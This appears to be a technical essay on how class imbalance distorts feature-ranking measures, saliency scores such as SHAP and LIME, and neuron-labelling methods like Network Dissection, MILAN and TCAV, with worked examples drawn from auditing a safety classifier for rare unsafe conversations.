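Cieslak and Chawla proposed Hellinger distance, an established measure of how far apart two distributions are, for choosing the splits in decision trees:

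**Hellinger distance = √[(√h − √f)² + (√(1 − h) − √(1 − f))²]**

It ranges from 0, when the rates are equal, to √2, when the feature separates the classes perfectly. The square roots give differences between small rates more weight than a plain subtraction would.

Forman (2003), in *An Extensive Empirical Study of Feature Selection Metrics for Text Classification*, introduced a fourth measure, bi-normal separation:

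**bi-normal separation = |F⁻¹(h) − F⁻¹(f)|**

F⁻¹ converts a share into the corresponding position on a standard bell curve. One can picture each case as having a hidden, normally distributed quantity, with the feature appearing when that quantity passes a threshold. Bi-normal separation is the distance between the thresholds for unsafe and safe cases. A rate of zero would put the threshold at infinity, so Forman replaces zero with 0.0005.

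| Feature | Difference of rates | Odds ratio | Hellinger distance | Bi-normal separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 4,078 | 0.14 | 2.4 |
| B | 0.57 | 48.5 | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| C | 0.40 | 9 | 0.46 | 1.3 |
| D | −0.60 | 0 | 0.86 | 3.5 |

None of these numbers depends on the base rate, but the measures disagree. A has by far the highest odds ratio but the lowest Hellinger distance. A measure that leaves out the base rate still involves other choices, such as how much to value a rare but very specific feature.

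Some of these measures also fail to solve the problem of sign. Hellinger distance and bi-normal separation both rank D first. Hellinger distance ranks these four features in the same order as information gain does on balanced data, so switching to it would have much the same effect here as rebalancing.

The difference of rates has a sign, but it treats one percentage point of hit rate as equal to one percentage point of false-positive rate. In the running example, a point of hit rate is 10 unsafe conversations, while a point of false-positive rate is 9,990 safe ones. Whether an auditor should prefer a measure that accounts for the difference in class size depends on the purpose of the audit.

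### Which measures made better classifiers?

Forman's 2003 study, the largest of these comparisons, covered 229 text-classification tasks, each separating one topic from the rest. On average, each task had 31 documents outside the topic for every one inside it. Forman scored every word with each of twelve measures, including a random ranking as a baseline, kept between 10 and 2,000 of the top words, and trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, on them.

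Bi-normal separation gave the best average F-measure, by a wide margin with 500 to 1,000 words. It came within 1% of the best result on 65% of the tasks, against 40% for information gain. Its advantage came from finding more of the documents in the topic (a higher hit rate). In a further experiment on abstracts of computer science papers, Forman gave more weight to words that mark membership and got good precision with relatively few words. Giving more weight to words that mark non-membership raised the hit rate but lowered precision. This may explain the advantage of bi-normal separation, which selects many of the words marking non-membership that information gain leaves out.

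Information gain was most often the best choice when precision was the goal, and on average it gave the best F-measure when only 20 to 50 words were allowed. These results count in its favour because many auditors want short lists and few false alarms.

The results were different in the most unbalanced tenth of the tasks, where documents outside the topic outnumbered those inside by more than 67 to 1. In these tasks, bi-normal separation had the best F-measure for any number of words, and its precision was substantially higher than information gain's. These tasks are the closest in the study to safety auditing, but there are only 23 of them. The running example has 999 safe conversations for every unsafe one, which is far more unbalanced than nearly all of the study's tasks.

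Forman's comparison of two measures isolates the role of the base rate quite well. One is the difference of rates, which ignores the class imbalance, and the other subtracts raw counts, a − b, which takes it into account. To Forman's surprise, the difference of rates produced better classifiers. The running example suggests why. By raw counts, A scores 15, B −29,370 and C −498,600, so any feature that is at all common among safe cases scores badly. Subtracting raw counts is a sensible way to judge a finished detector when all errors are equally bad, but a poor way to choose features for one, since a classifier can combine several features that would each raise too many false alarms alone.

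Cieslak and Chawla ran a similar test with decision trees on 19 datasets, including mammograms and satellite images of oil spills. The rarer class made up 2% to 37% of cases. They compared four kinds of tree by AUROC. Trees built with Hellinger distance had an average rank of 1.6, compared with 2.9 for those built with C4.5, an algorithm based on information gain. The difference was statistically significant but often small. On the mammograms, the most unbalanced dataset, AUROC rose from 0.889 with C4.5 to 0.912 with Hellinger distance.

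When they rebalanced the training data by removing common cases and adding synthetic rare ones, most of that advantage disappeared and the average ranks were 2.1 and 2.2. So an analyst who trains on balanced data has less to gain from a skew-insensitive measure. Yin, Ge and colleagues (2013), in *Feature selection for high-dimensional imbalanced data*, used Hellinger distance to select features instead of splits and also reported better results than with existing methods.

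All these studies judged a measure by the performance of the classifier it helped to build. An auditor already has a classifier and wants to understand it, and features that work well together may poorly describe what the classifier is doing. The results are therefore better evidence about which measures work under class imbalance than about which list of features a person should read.

### When easy classes crowd out hard ones

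Safety teams often divide "unsafe" into several categories, such as malware, self-harm and fraud. *A Pitfall and Solution in Multi-Class Feature Selection for Text Classification* (Forman, 2004) shows how selection can go wrong when each feature gets a single information gain score across all the categories and only the highest-scoring features are kept. The problem came up when a support division at Hewlett-Packard wanted to sort millions of technical documents by topic, and the usual methods of selecting words performed badly.

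This happened because some topics had many excellent words, which filled the list. Topics with only weaker words got few or none, although they needed the most help. Forman calls this the siren pitfall. A folder for German emails would be an extreme case, since almost any German word identifies it, and those words could displace all the words that help distinguish the other folders.

This can happen even when no class is rare. Forman demonstrated it on 1,800 abstracts of computer science papers, 50 from each of 36 fields. Classification using the 500 words with the highest overall information gain had an average F-measure of 50%. Choosing the best remaining word for each field in turn raised the average to 61.2%. Most fields improved, especially the difficult ones, and a few easy ones got slightly worse. Ranking words by their highest score for any single field still left several difficult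 fields with no words among the top 100.

Across 19 datasets, most with classes of unequal size, choosing words for each class in turn also worked better than using a single ranking, particularly for short lists. A support vector machine did better with 100 words chosen this way than with any number of words chosen by ordinary information gain.

The ceiling also puts rare categories at a disadvantage. A harm found in 0.01% of conversations can contribute at most 0.0015 bits to an overall score, however distinctive its features are. An auditor can avoid both problems by taking the top features from each category separately. But, as Forman points out, a category with no informative features will then fill places on the list that could have gone to better features from another category.

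## What is a saliency score measured against?

Saliency scores describe a model's behaviour, unlike lift, information gain and similar measures, which an analyst can compute from labelled data without a model. To divide a classifier's output for one input among the parts of that input, a saliency method compares the output with what the classifier returns for a reference, which is some other input or set of inputs. Changing the share of unsafe cases in the reference can change the scores, even if the classifier and the input stay the same.

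### Four methods and their references

Gradient saliency measures how fast the output changes when one part of the input changes very slightly. In text, that part is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model. The score is measured against a near-copy of the input, so the method needs no other data.

Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline that the analyst chooses, such as an empty text. The method moves from the baseline to the input in small steps, averages each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the feature's difference between input and baseline. The scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* illustrates the effect of the baseline with a model that multiplies two numbers. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), each number gets a score of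 ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the first number gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the baseline.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. This model's coefficients are the scores. They are measured against the altered copies, so they depend on how the analyst makes and weights those copies.

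SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses background data, a set of inputs that represents the ordinary case. It keeps some features of the input, fills in the rest with values from background cases, and averages the classifier's outputs. It then measures how much this average changes when one more feature takes its real value. The change depends on which features are already in place, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders of adding the features. The contributions of all features add up to

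**output for the input − average output on the background data**

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) argues that the background data helps define the quantity SHAP estimates. Analysts often reduce a large background to save computing time. A random sample approximates the original data, but a summary by cluster centres defines a different reference, so the correct SHAP values are different too.

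### One conversation, two backgrounds

Suppose a linear classifier adds up the weights of the features in a conversation and returns the log-odds that the conversation is unsafe. Its average output is −6.9 on deployment traffic and 0 on a balanced sample. One conversation scores 0, meaning a 50% probability of being unsafe. Its SHAP contributions must add up to 0 − (−6.9) = 6.9 if the background is deployment traffic, but to 0 if it is the balanced sample.

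Both results are correct, but they compare the conversation with different backgrounds. The two averages imply that safe conversations score about −6.9 on average and unsafe ones about +6.9, so this conversation is halfway between them. The result for the traffic background explains why it scores so much higher than an ordinary conversation. The result for the balanced background explains how it differs from an even mix of safe and unsafe conversations, and the total is 0 because the features that raise the score cancel out those that lower it. An auditor who didn't know which background the tool had used might take that 0 to mean that the classifier had detected nothing alarming.

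For a linear classifier, SHAP has a simple formula if it fills in each missing feature straight from the background:

**contribution = weight × (value in the input − average value in the background)**

If each feature's weight is the natural logarithm of its odds ratio, B has a weight of 3.9. B occurs in 3% of traffic and 31.5% of the balanced sample. Measured against traffic, its presence contributes 3.8 and its absence −0.1. Measured against the balanced sample, its presence contributes 2.7 and its absence −1.2. The absence of B would therefore hardly show up in an explanation that uses traffic as the baseline, but it looks like a clear sign of safety when the baseline is the balanced sample.

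Some analysts use only safe cases as the background. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this for systems that detect network attacks, so that the scores contrast each record with benign ones. When unsafe cases are rare, this is almost the same as drawing the background at random from all traffic. In the running example, a random background of 100 conversations has a 90% chance of containing no unsafe ones.

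*VARSHAP* (2025) treats the dependence on background data as a flaw. In one of its tests, the SHAP scores for a fixed point changed considerably when data far from that point changed, both for trained networks and for the known functions behind the data. *RelShap* (2026), by contrast, argues that the choice of reference data has a negligible effect as long as their distribution is close to that of the training data. It also cites earlier work in which a heavily skewed or manipulated background substantially distorted explanations. A safety classifier trained on balanced data and deployed on ordinary traffic does not meet *RelShap*'s condition.

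### Probabilities and log-odds

The size of a score also depends on whether the method explains a probability or its log-odds. B's likelihood ratio of 20 adds 3.0 to the log-odds whatever the base rate. The same ratio raises a probability of 0.1% to 2.0%, a gain of 1.9 percentage points, but raises a probability of 50% to 95%, a gain of 45 points. On the probability scale, the same evidence therefore looks about 24 times weaker at a base rate of 0.1% than at 50%.

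Gradients of a class probability also shrink when the probability is low. The gradient of a probability p equals the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.001 at 0.1%. This factor is the same for every part of one input, so it doesn't change how the parts rank, but it makes scores from different inputs hard to compare.

Suppose a developer retrains a logistic regression on balanced data and only its constant term changes. If the background stays the same, SHAP contributions on the log-odds scale also stay the same, because subtracting the background average cancels the constant. On the probability scale, they generally change. LIME behaves similarly. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues point out that on the log-odds scale, it recovers a logistic regression's coefficients, given enough samples and no complexity penalty. Switching to log-odds is therefore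 a quick way to check whether two explanations differ in more than scale.

### Averaging over a dataset

Each saliency score describes a single input, so to give an overview of a model, many tools average each feature's absolute scores over a whole dataset and rank the features by the result. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten machine-learning developers, all of whom used such rankings in their work.

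When one class is rare, the average mostly describes the other class. The table shows this for the linear classifier above. The first two averages use the same data as both the background and the cases to explain. The last covers only the unsafe conversations and uses traffic as the background.

| Feature | Weight | Mean absolute score, traffic | Mean absolute score, balanced sample | Mean absolute score, unsafe conversations only |
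|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.3 | 0.0004 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| B | 3.9 | 0.23 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| C | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.92 | 1.1 |

Averaged over all traffic, C ranks first although it has the smallest weight. About half of all conversations contain it, so both its presence and its absence change the score noticeably. B scores low because 97% of conversations lack it, and its absence barely changes the score. Averaging over unsafe conversations alone puts B first. A still comes last, because most unsafe conversations don't contain it either.

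Okeson and colleagues found a similar problem with features that matter for only a few cases, though they did not study class imbalance. They trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute score but second by range, the difference between its highest and lowest scores. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute score, yet it was among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Working hours had a much lower mean (0.43, against 0.73 for capital gain) but was in the top three for 34%.

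They therefore tried showing developers several rankings side by side. These ranked features by the mean of their scores, the range, how often each feature was in the top three, and a "typical range" between the 5th and 95th percentiles. The typical range would be a poor choice for rare harms. In the linear example, it is zero for both A and B because each occurs in fewer than 5% of conversations.

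Seven of the ten developers tested the rankings. Five used disagreements between the rankings to look for new insights or start debugging. One noticed a group of patients in a health dataset with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, an unrealistic value. The extra rankings also made participants less certain that they understood the model. The researchers had hoped for this because the usual ranking tends to make people overconfident. However, participants worried about how long the comparison would take.

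### Three experiments with unbalanced classes

An explanation can change under class imbalance because the reference changed, because retraining changed the model, or by chance. Experiments differ in which of these causes they can separate.

In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict death in hospital from 21 variables, using data on 44,918 intensive-care patients with a mortality rate of 8.8%. They then computed SHAP values for the same model with two backgrounds, one with 8.8% deaths and one with 50%. With the unbalanced background, they marked 14 scores that departed from the general trend for their variable. Eleven of these anomalies disappeared with the balanced background, and two more disappeared when they also balanced the set of patients whose predictions they were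 explaining.

Retraining cannot explain the change, since the network stayed the same. Liu and colleagues regard most of the anomalies as noise caused by imbalance. However, a score that departs from the trend is not necessarily wrong, because the same blood value can affect the network's output differently depending on a patient's other values.

They also tested whether the new ranking was better by training networks on only the top-ranked variables. With three variables, AUROC rose from 0.733 to 0.747, and with four it rose from 0.756 to 0.770. With 12 or more, there was almost no difference. The gains are about as large as the margin of error on the original network's AUROC, which was 0.827 with a 95% interval from 0.814 to 0.841. With four variables, backgrounds with 20%, 30% or 40% deaths brought no improvement, which is odd if balance itself helps. The study shows that the reference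 matters, but it is weak evidence that a balanced reference is better.

Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, used UK primary-care records of about 1.4 million people, 0.6% of whom had lung cancer. They trained separate XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees), random forest and neural network models on subsets with different shares of cancer cases, from 50% down to the original 0.6%. For 100 test patients, they ranked each model's features with LIME and with SHAP, then compared the top ten with those from the same type of model trained on the 50% subset. With both methods, agreement fell as the imbalance grew. At the original mix, fewer than 10% of the features in the two lists held the same rank.

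That measure is strict. If the tenth feature moves to the top and the others each slip by one place, the lists still contain the same ten features, but the agreement in rank is zero. Rai and colleagues did not compare models trained repeatedly on the same mix, so we can't tell how much disagreement retraining alone would have produced. The subsets also had the same total size, so the 1% subset contained a fortieth as many cancer cases as the 40% subset. AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.73 and generally fell as imbalance increased, and a model that has learned less about cancer should have a different explanation.

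Part of the change was only in scale. For one patient with cancer, LIME's coefficient for age in the XGBoost model fell from 0.15 with balanced training data to 0.01 with the original class mix, and the SHAP value for smoking fell from 0.16 to 0.05. The SHAP values are in units of probability, so they shrink when the class becomes rarer.

Partial dependence plots help to separate the two effects. Each point on such a plot is the model's average prediction when every case in the data is given the same value for one feature. In the XGBoost plots for age, the predicted risk peaked near 60% with balanced training and slightly above 1.5% with the original mix. Converting 60% to a base rate of 0.6% gives roughly 0.9%, so the base rate alone could account for a drop of that size, but not for the change from a steady rise with age to an erratic curve. The neural network trained on the original mix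 also gave former heavy smokers a higher risk than current heavy smokers, while the random forest kept broadly similar patterns. Retraining therefore changed what XGBoost and the neural network learned, beyond the base rate.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied chance differences between retrained models. In a simulation published in May 2026, they created ten features in two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group, and trained 30 models at each class ratio. They counted the pairs of features within a group whose ranking order often flipped between models.

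| Class ratio | Unstable pairs, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 7 |
| 1 to 3 | 19 |
| 1 to 5 | 20 |
| 1 to 10 | 20 |
| 1 to 20 | 20 |

Their explanation is that a small class constrains the model less, so more models with different rankings fit the data almost equally well. The count includes only pairs of strongly correlated features, which a model can partly substitute for each other, so it does not show that rankings of unrelated features become arbitrary.

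Another of their experiments compares the instability from retraining with the instability from choosing background cases at random. They computed SHAP values for one neural network on a breast cancer dataset 20 times, using a different random background of 50 cases each time. Of the 435 feature pairs, 11% were unstable, and the share fell to 4% with 200 background cases. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% of pairs were unstable. Some of the instability across retrained models may come from the test data, because each random seed also changed the split between training and test cases. When they used a fixed test set for XGBoost models on the same dataset, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%. The simulation with unbalanced classes may overstate instability for the same reason.

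Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models, which gives interchangeable features nearly equal scores. That makes sense for someone who wants to know which features are associated with a disease or a harm. An auditor of a deployed classifier usually has a single model to explain, and an average over 25 others may not describe it. For that auditor, instability across retraining mainly means that the explanation may no longer hold after the next update.

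### Showing the base rate separately

SHAP folds the base rate into the average that it subtracts, which is why B's contribution in the linear example depended on the background. Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, argued that an explanation should instead present base rates separately from the relevance of the input. The weight-of-evidence method that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested in 2021 does this by showing the starting log-odds and the evidence as separate terms. For feature B, the evidence is 3.0 in any sample. Only the starting log-odds change, from −6.9 in traffic (which leads to 2%) to 0 in a balanced sample (which leads to 95%).

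With several features, the method adds up the evidence from each one, given the features before it. The order of the features can therefore affect their individual values but not the total. With many classes, the method can explain a prediction in stages, for example first why a disease is viral rather than bacterial, then why it is flu rather than another viral disease.

Even when the terms are separated, people may not combine them. The tutorial for the 2021 interview study included a table that rated weights of evidence from 2.3 to 4.61 as "strong", and B falls in that range. "Strong" fairly describes the evidence, but a reader could easily take it as a conclusion about the conversation.

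The researchers interviewed ten practitioners, chosen at random from 41 who had answered a survey. The ten had between one and 20 years of experience in machine learning, but they rated their familiarity with posterior class probabilities at an average of 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 7. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, they used the tool to explain a model that sorted news articles into six categories.

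Besides the difficulty with prior class probabilities, some participants confused a negative weight of evidence with a negative feature value, and two gave wrong answers as a result. Participants who spent longer on the tutorial tended to answer more accurately.

Participants coped with questions that depended on the priors, but the study had no comparison group using a tool that hid the priors, so it cannot show that displaying them is why participants coped. The task was also a mild test of base-rate neglect. With six categories, the average base rate is about 17%, and ignoring it causes far smaller errors than ignoring a base rate of 0.1%.

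The method is also limited in practice because it requires the probability of the input's features within each class, which most classifiers do not compute. The analyst has to fit a second model to estimate this, which is difficult for complex data such as images. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues fit that second model to the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels. The resulting evidence concerns what the classifier will classify as unsafe, and an auditor still needs labelled cases to find out how often the classifier is right.

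## How do neurons and directions get concept labels, and what does rarity do to the labels?

Unlike the words of a conversation, which saliency methods can score directly, a neuron means nothing to a reader until someone labels it. A neuron is one of the many numbers that a network computes between input and output. Researchers developed the main labelling methods on image classifiers between about 2015 and 2022. Methods for newer vision and language models still build on the same ideas, which differ considerably in how they treat rare concepts.

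### Strongest activations and class averages

In the simplest method, an analyst runs a large set of images through the network, picks out the ones that activate a neuron most strongly, and names the neuron after whatever they have in common. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe a version from 2015 in which people looked at each neuron's 60 strongest images. A neuron counted as an object detector if more than 75% of them showed the same thing:

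**precision in the top 60 = images of the concept among the 60 strongest ÷ 60**

A high score is more informative for a rare concept, since chance alone would put few of its images in the top 60. But the set always has 60 images, so for a concept with many images, a neuron can score 100% and still miss nearly all of them. Such a neuron would resemble feature A in the running example, which has high precision and a tiny hit rate. No neuron can exceed the 75% threshold for a concept with 45 images or fewer.

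The data also has to contain some examples of the concept. Suppose a neuron detects a harm that occurs in 0.01% of conversations, and an analyst runs 10,000 random conversations through the model. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the harm, in which case the analyst will name the neuron after something else.

Class-conditional mean activation selectivity uses averages instead of extremes:

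**selectivity = (mean activation inside the class − mean outside it) ÷ (sum of the two means)**

Each mean covers only its own group, so the base rate does not affect the score. For a feature that is either present or absent, the two means are the hit rate and the false-positive rate, so B scores 0.90 at any base rate.

The measure can also give misleadingly high scores to neurons that are rarely active. Gale and colleagues give an invented example in which a neuron responds to only one image, from a class of 100. Its selectivity for that class is 1.0, the maximum, even though it doesn't respond to the other 99 images. They then examined AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 1,000 categories. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons they sampled scored above 0.9. One neuron in that layer scored 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", but the most common category among the images that activated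 it most strongly was "orangutan", at 14%.

### The Monarch butterfly unit

The best-known example in the study is fc6.1199, a neuron in AlexNet's first fully connected layer. Gale and colleagues recorded its response to the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. Of these, 1,241 showed Monarch butterflies, a base rate of 0.17%.

The unit counts as a butterfly detector by the older measures. Butterflies make up 98% of the 60 images that activate it most strongly, and its selectivity is 0.92. However, those 60 images include 59 of the 1,241 butterfly images, or 5%, and 72 butterfly images don't activate the unit at all.

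A selectivity of 0.92 means that butterfly images activate the unit 24 times as strongly, on average, as other images. The mean for butterflies is 39.2, so the mean for other images must be about 1.6. But there are 580 times as many other images, so butterflies account for only about 4% of the unit's total activation.

Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold with the largest difference between hit rate and false-positive rate. At that threshold the difference was high, at 0.82, yet they report that more than 99% of the images above it showed something other than a Monarch butterfly.

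They confusingly call this last figure a false-alarm rate, which their methods section defines as the share of non-butterflies that exceed the threshold. That share cannot be 99%, because even a perfect hit rate would then exceed it by only 0.01. The figure is the share of above-threshold activations that come from non-butterflies, which equals one minus precision. It also seems slightly too high. The 72 butterflies with zero activation limit the hit rate to about 94%, so the false-alarm rate is at most 12%, and non-butterflies can make up no more than about 98.7% of the activations above the threshold.

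This result is partly due to the choice of threshold. Gale and colleagues chose the threshold using a difference of rates, which ignores the base rate, so 12 butterflies count as much as 7,203 other images. They then judged the unit with a measure that includes the base rate. A stricter threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more butterflies.

The share of active images that are butterflies also depends on the number of categories. If the hit rate were 90% and the false-positive rate 8%, which would fit the reported difference, butterflies would make up about 2% of the active images in this dataset but 56% in a collection of ten equally common categories.

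Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between asking whether the neuron responds to most butterflies and asking whether most of the images it responds to are butterflies. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats concepts as sets of data points and shows formally that learning a concept and interpreting a neuron need not agree.

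Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers, but a unit can still be useful to the network without being an object detector. They accept that one unit responds to features that are more common in Monarch butterflies than in other categories. They also cite a 2018 ablation study in which removing the most selective units tended to harm recognition of the corresponding category more than recognition of others.

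Another study from 2018 found that highly selective units were not especially important to a network's performance. The two findings may be compatible, because losing all ability to recognise one of 1,000 equally common categories would lower a network's overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Later layers can also combine many units that are each poor detectors alone. A unit can therefore matter to a classifier's decisions about a rare harm even if most of its activations have nothing to do with that harm.

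### Overlap with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, wanted to label neurons without having people look at each one. They assembled a collection of images with marked regions for more than a thousand concepts, such as colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each neuron, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions, and marked those positions as its active region. They then compared this region with the region for every concept:

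**overlap = area in both regions ÷ area in at least one of them**

Both areas are summed over the dataset. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeds 0.04, and its label is the concept with the highest overlap.

The fixed 0.5% limits the score. If a concept covers 0.5% of the image area, a perfect match scores 1. If it covers 0.02% or 12.5%, the best possible match scores 0.04, so the neuron fails. Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9% of the area and cannot score much above 0.055. These limits are approximate because Bau and colleagues count only images with at least one label from the same category, such as texture, and a neuron may be active in more or less than 0.5% of that subset.

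In terms of the four counts in the first section's table, overlap is a / (a + b + c). This leaves out d, the cases with neither the feature nor the class, but the base rate still affects overlap through b.

| Feature | Overlap with "unsafe", traffic | Overlap with "unsafe", balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.019 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.002 | 0.60 |

In traffic, A and B have almost the same overlap, A because it misses most unsafe conversations and B because it includes too many safe ones. Neither they nor C would pass the 0.04 mark. In a balanced sample, B and C pass easily, and C moves ahead of B.

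Gale and colleagues tested units that Network Dissection had identified as bus detectors on 100,000 images, 300 of which showed buses. The unit with the highest overlap in their test, 0.17, was active to some degree for every bus image, but also for 91% of the others. Buses made up 27% of the 100 images that activated it most strongly, a lift of 90 over their base rate of 0.3%. The unit has clearly learned something related to buses, but "bus detector" is a misleading name.

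*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises a different objection, that overlap does not show whether a unit plays the concept's role in the network. It also notes that few units pass even the 4% cut-off. Bau and colleagues, however, mainly wanted to compare networks, and they found that changing the cut-off did not change how the networks ranked. In the last convolutional layer of one AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels for units that people could interpret, compared with 91% of the labels written by humans.

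### MILAN and the penalty for common descriptions

Network Dissection can only use concepts that someone has marked in advance. MILAN, the method introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes a description instead. It starts from the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly and keeps the regions where the activation is in its top 1%. A captioning model estimates how likely a person would be to describe those regions with a given phrase. A language model estimates how likely a person would be to use the phrase for any neuron. MILAN then chooses the description with the highest value of

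**log p(description | regions) − λ × log p(description)**

This formula gives pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of lift, when λ = 1, and reduces to ordinary captioning, with no penalty for common descriptions, when λ = 0. It can also rank features that might describe the unsafe conversations in the running example, with the hit rate as the first probability and the share of all conversations with the feature as the second. The table omits the logarithm, which does not affect the order.

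| Feature | λ = 0 (hit rate) | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 (lift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.17 | 800 |
| B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 19.6 |
| C | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.8 |

MILAN penalizes common descriptions, but it sets the penalty's weight, λ, to 0.2 because the full penalty (λ = 1) discouraged words such as "the" and made the descriptions ungrammatical. With λ = 0.2, a description 100 times rarer than another gets only a 2.5-fold advantage, instead of a 100-fold one. MILAN also scores only 50 candidates, chosen by the captioning model alone, so it may never score a rare but apt description.

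The base rate in this formula is the probability of the description, not of the concept, and MILAN learns it from 60,000 human descriptions of about 20,000 neurons. A concept therefore gets a rarity bonus if annotators seldom mention it and a penalty if they mention it often, regardless of how common the concept is in the data.

The penalty seems to help. On four networks left out of the training data, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 for agreement with human descriptions, which was 0.01 to 0.08 higher than plain captioning. But the human annotators, like MILAN, had seen only the images that activated each neuron most strongly. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) object in *CoSy* that this kind of test measures agreement about the extreme end of a neuron's activity, which may not represent its overall behaviour.

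The labels can still be accurate enough to act on. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on images that often had the correct category written in a corner, then tested it on images with random text. Deleting 13 neurons whose labels mentioned text raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points from 58.8%. In another, they used MILAN to audit models trained on photographs with blurred faces. They found 142 face-selective neurons, compared with 213 in models trained on the original photographs. Some appeared to prefer female or Asian faces. Such an audit can reveal that a model has these neurons, but it does not show how often they respond to something else.

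### Concept activation vectors

A concept may correspond to a direction in a network's activity instead of a single neuron. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced, measures whether a model's output is sensitive to such a direction. To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activity on the two sets. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. For each zebra picture, the analyst then calculates whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the network's output for "zebra":

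**TCAV score = zebra pictures for which the step raises the output ÷ all zebra pictures**

The score does not depend on the class's base rate, because it uses only inputs from that class. It does not depend on the concept's frequency either, because the method measures the effect of adding a little of the concept, whether or not the concept is present. The score counts only the sign of that effect, not its size.

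The linear safety classifier from the previous section has the same weights for every conversation, so a step towards A, B or C always raises its output. If the concept vectors match these features exactly, all three get a TCAV score of 1, even though A is missing from 98% of unsafe conversations. An auditor therefore cannot infer from a high score how often the concept occurs in the class.

The same difference appears in a real medical network that Kim and colleagues tested, which grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 to level 4. A type of aneurysm more common at level 2 had a fairly high TCAV score for level 1, which was consistent with the network's tendency to grade level 1 cases as level 2. The score was informative about this error, but it would have misled a doctor who took it as a description of level 1 patients.

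Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless vectors by repeating the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and testing whether the average score differs from 0.5. This test doesn't catch every misleading result. In *Best of both worlds* (2021), a network learned to classify bars by orientation, a task to which colour was irrelevant, and classified the test data perfectly. TCAV still found colour significant in two of three layers. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a misleadingly high score for "red" in a model that probably did not use colour, and attributes it to the association between concept vectors.

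Class imbalance also arises when analysts train the concept vector, because they often have about 50 examples of a concept and an almost unlimited supply of random pictures. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) studies what happens when the number of random pictures grows and the number of concept examples stays fixed. In logistic regression, the constant term absorbs the growing imbalance and the vector's direction stabilizes. Using ten times as many random pictures reduces the vector's variance about tenfold.

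The TCAV score may still be unstable. If the true effect is close to zero for some inputs, a tiny change in the vector can flip the effect's sign. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the scores of several vectors, each trained on a modest number of random pictures. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, prefer to train one vector on all the data and replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one, so that an effect near zero counts as about half. By their analysis, this can match the average score from repeated training with no more variance.

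Schnoor and colleagues also warn against judging a concept vector by the accuracy of its classifier when the data are very unbalanced. With 50 striped pictures and 5,000 random ones, a classifier that always answers "random" is 99% accurate. An analyst who took this accuracy as proof that the network represents stripes would be neglecting the base rate.

### What newer methods do about rare concepts

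Several newer methods for vision models make up for the shortage of examples by generating images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) checks a label by generating images of it and measuring how strongly they activate the neuron. *LINE* (2026) starts from 50 real images of each class, then uses generated images while it searches for a label. A rare concept gets as many images as a common one, but these images don't reflect how often the concept naturally occurs. A good result therefore does not mean that most of the neuron's activations in ordinary data involve the concept.

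In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) add hard negatives to neuron labeling. For each image that strongly activates a neuron, they find the most similar image that activates it less than average, and they remove what the two images share from the label. The images that most strongly activated one neuron nearly all contained spiders, so older methods labeled it "spider" or "garden spider". The similar images that activated it weakly contained spiders and insects but no webs, so the new method correctly labeled it "spider web". Images generated from the new method's labels activated the neurons 14% more strongly on average than images generated from SemanticLens labels.

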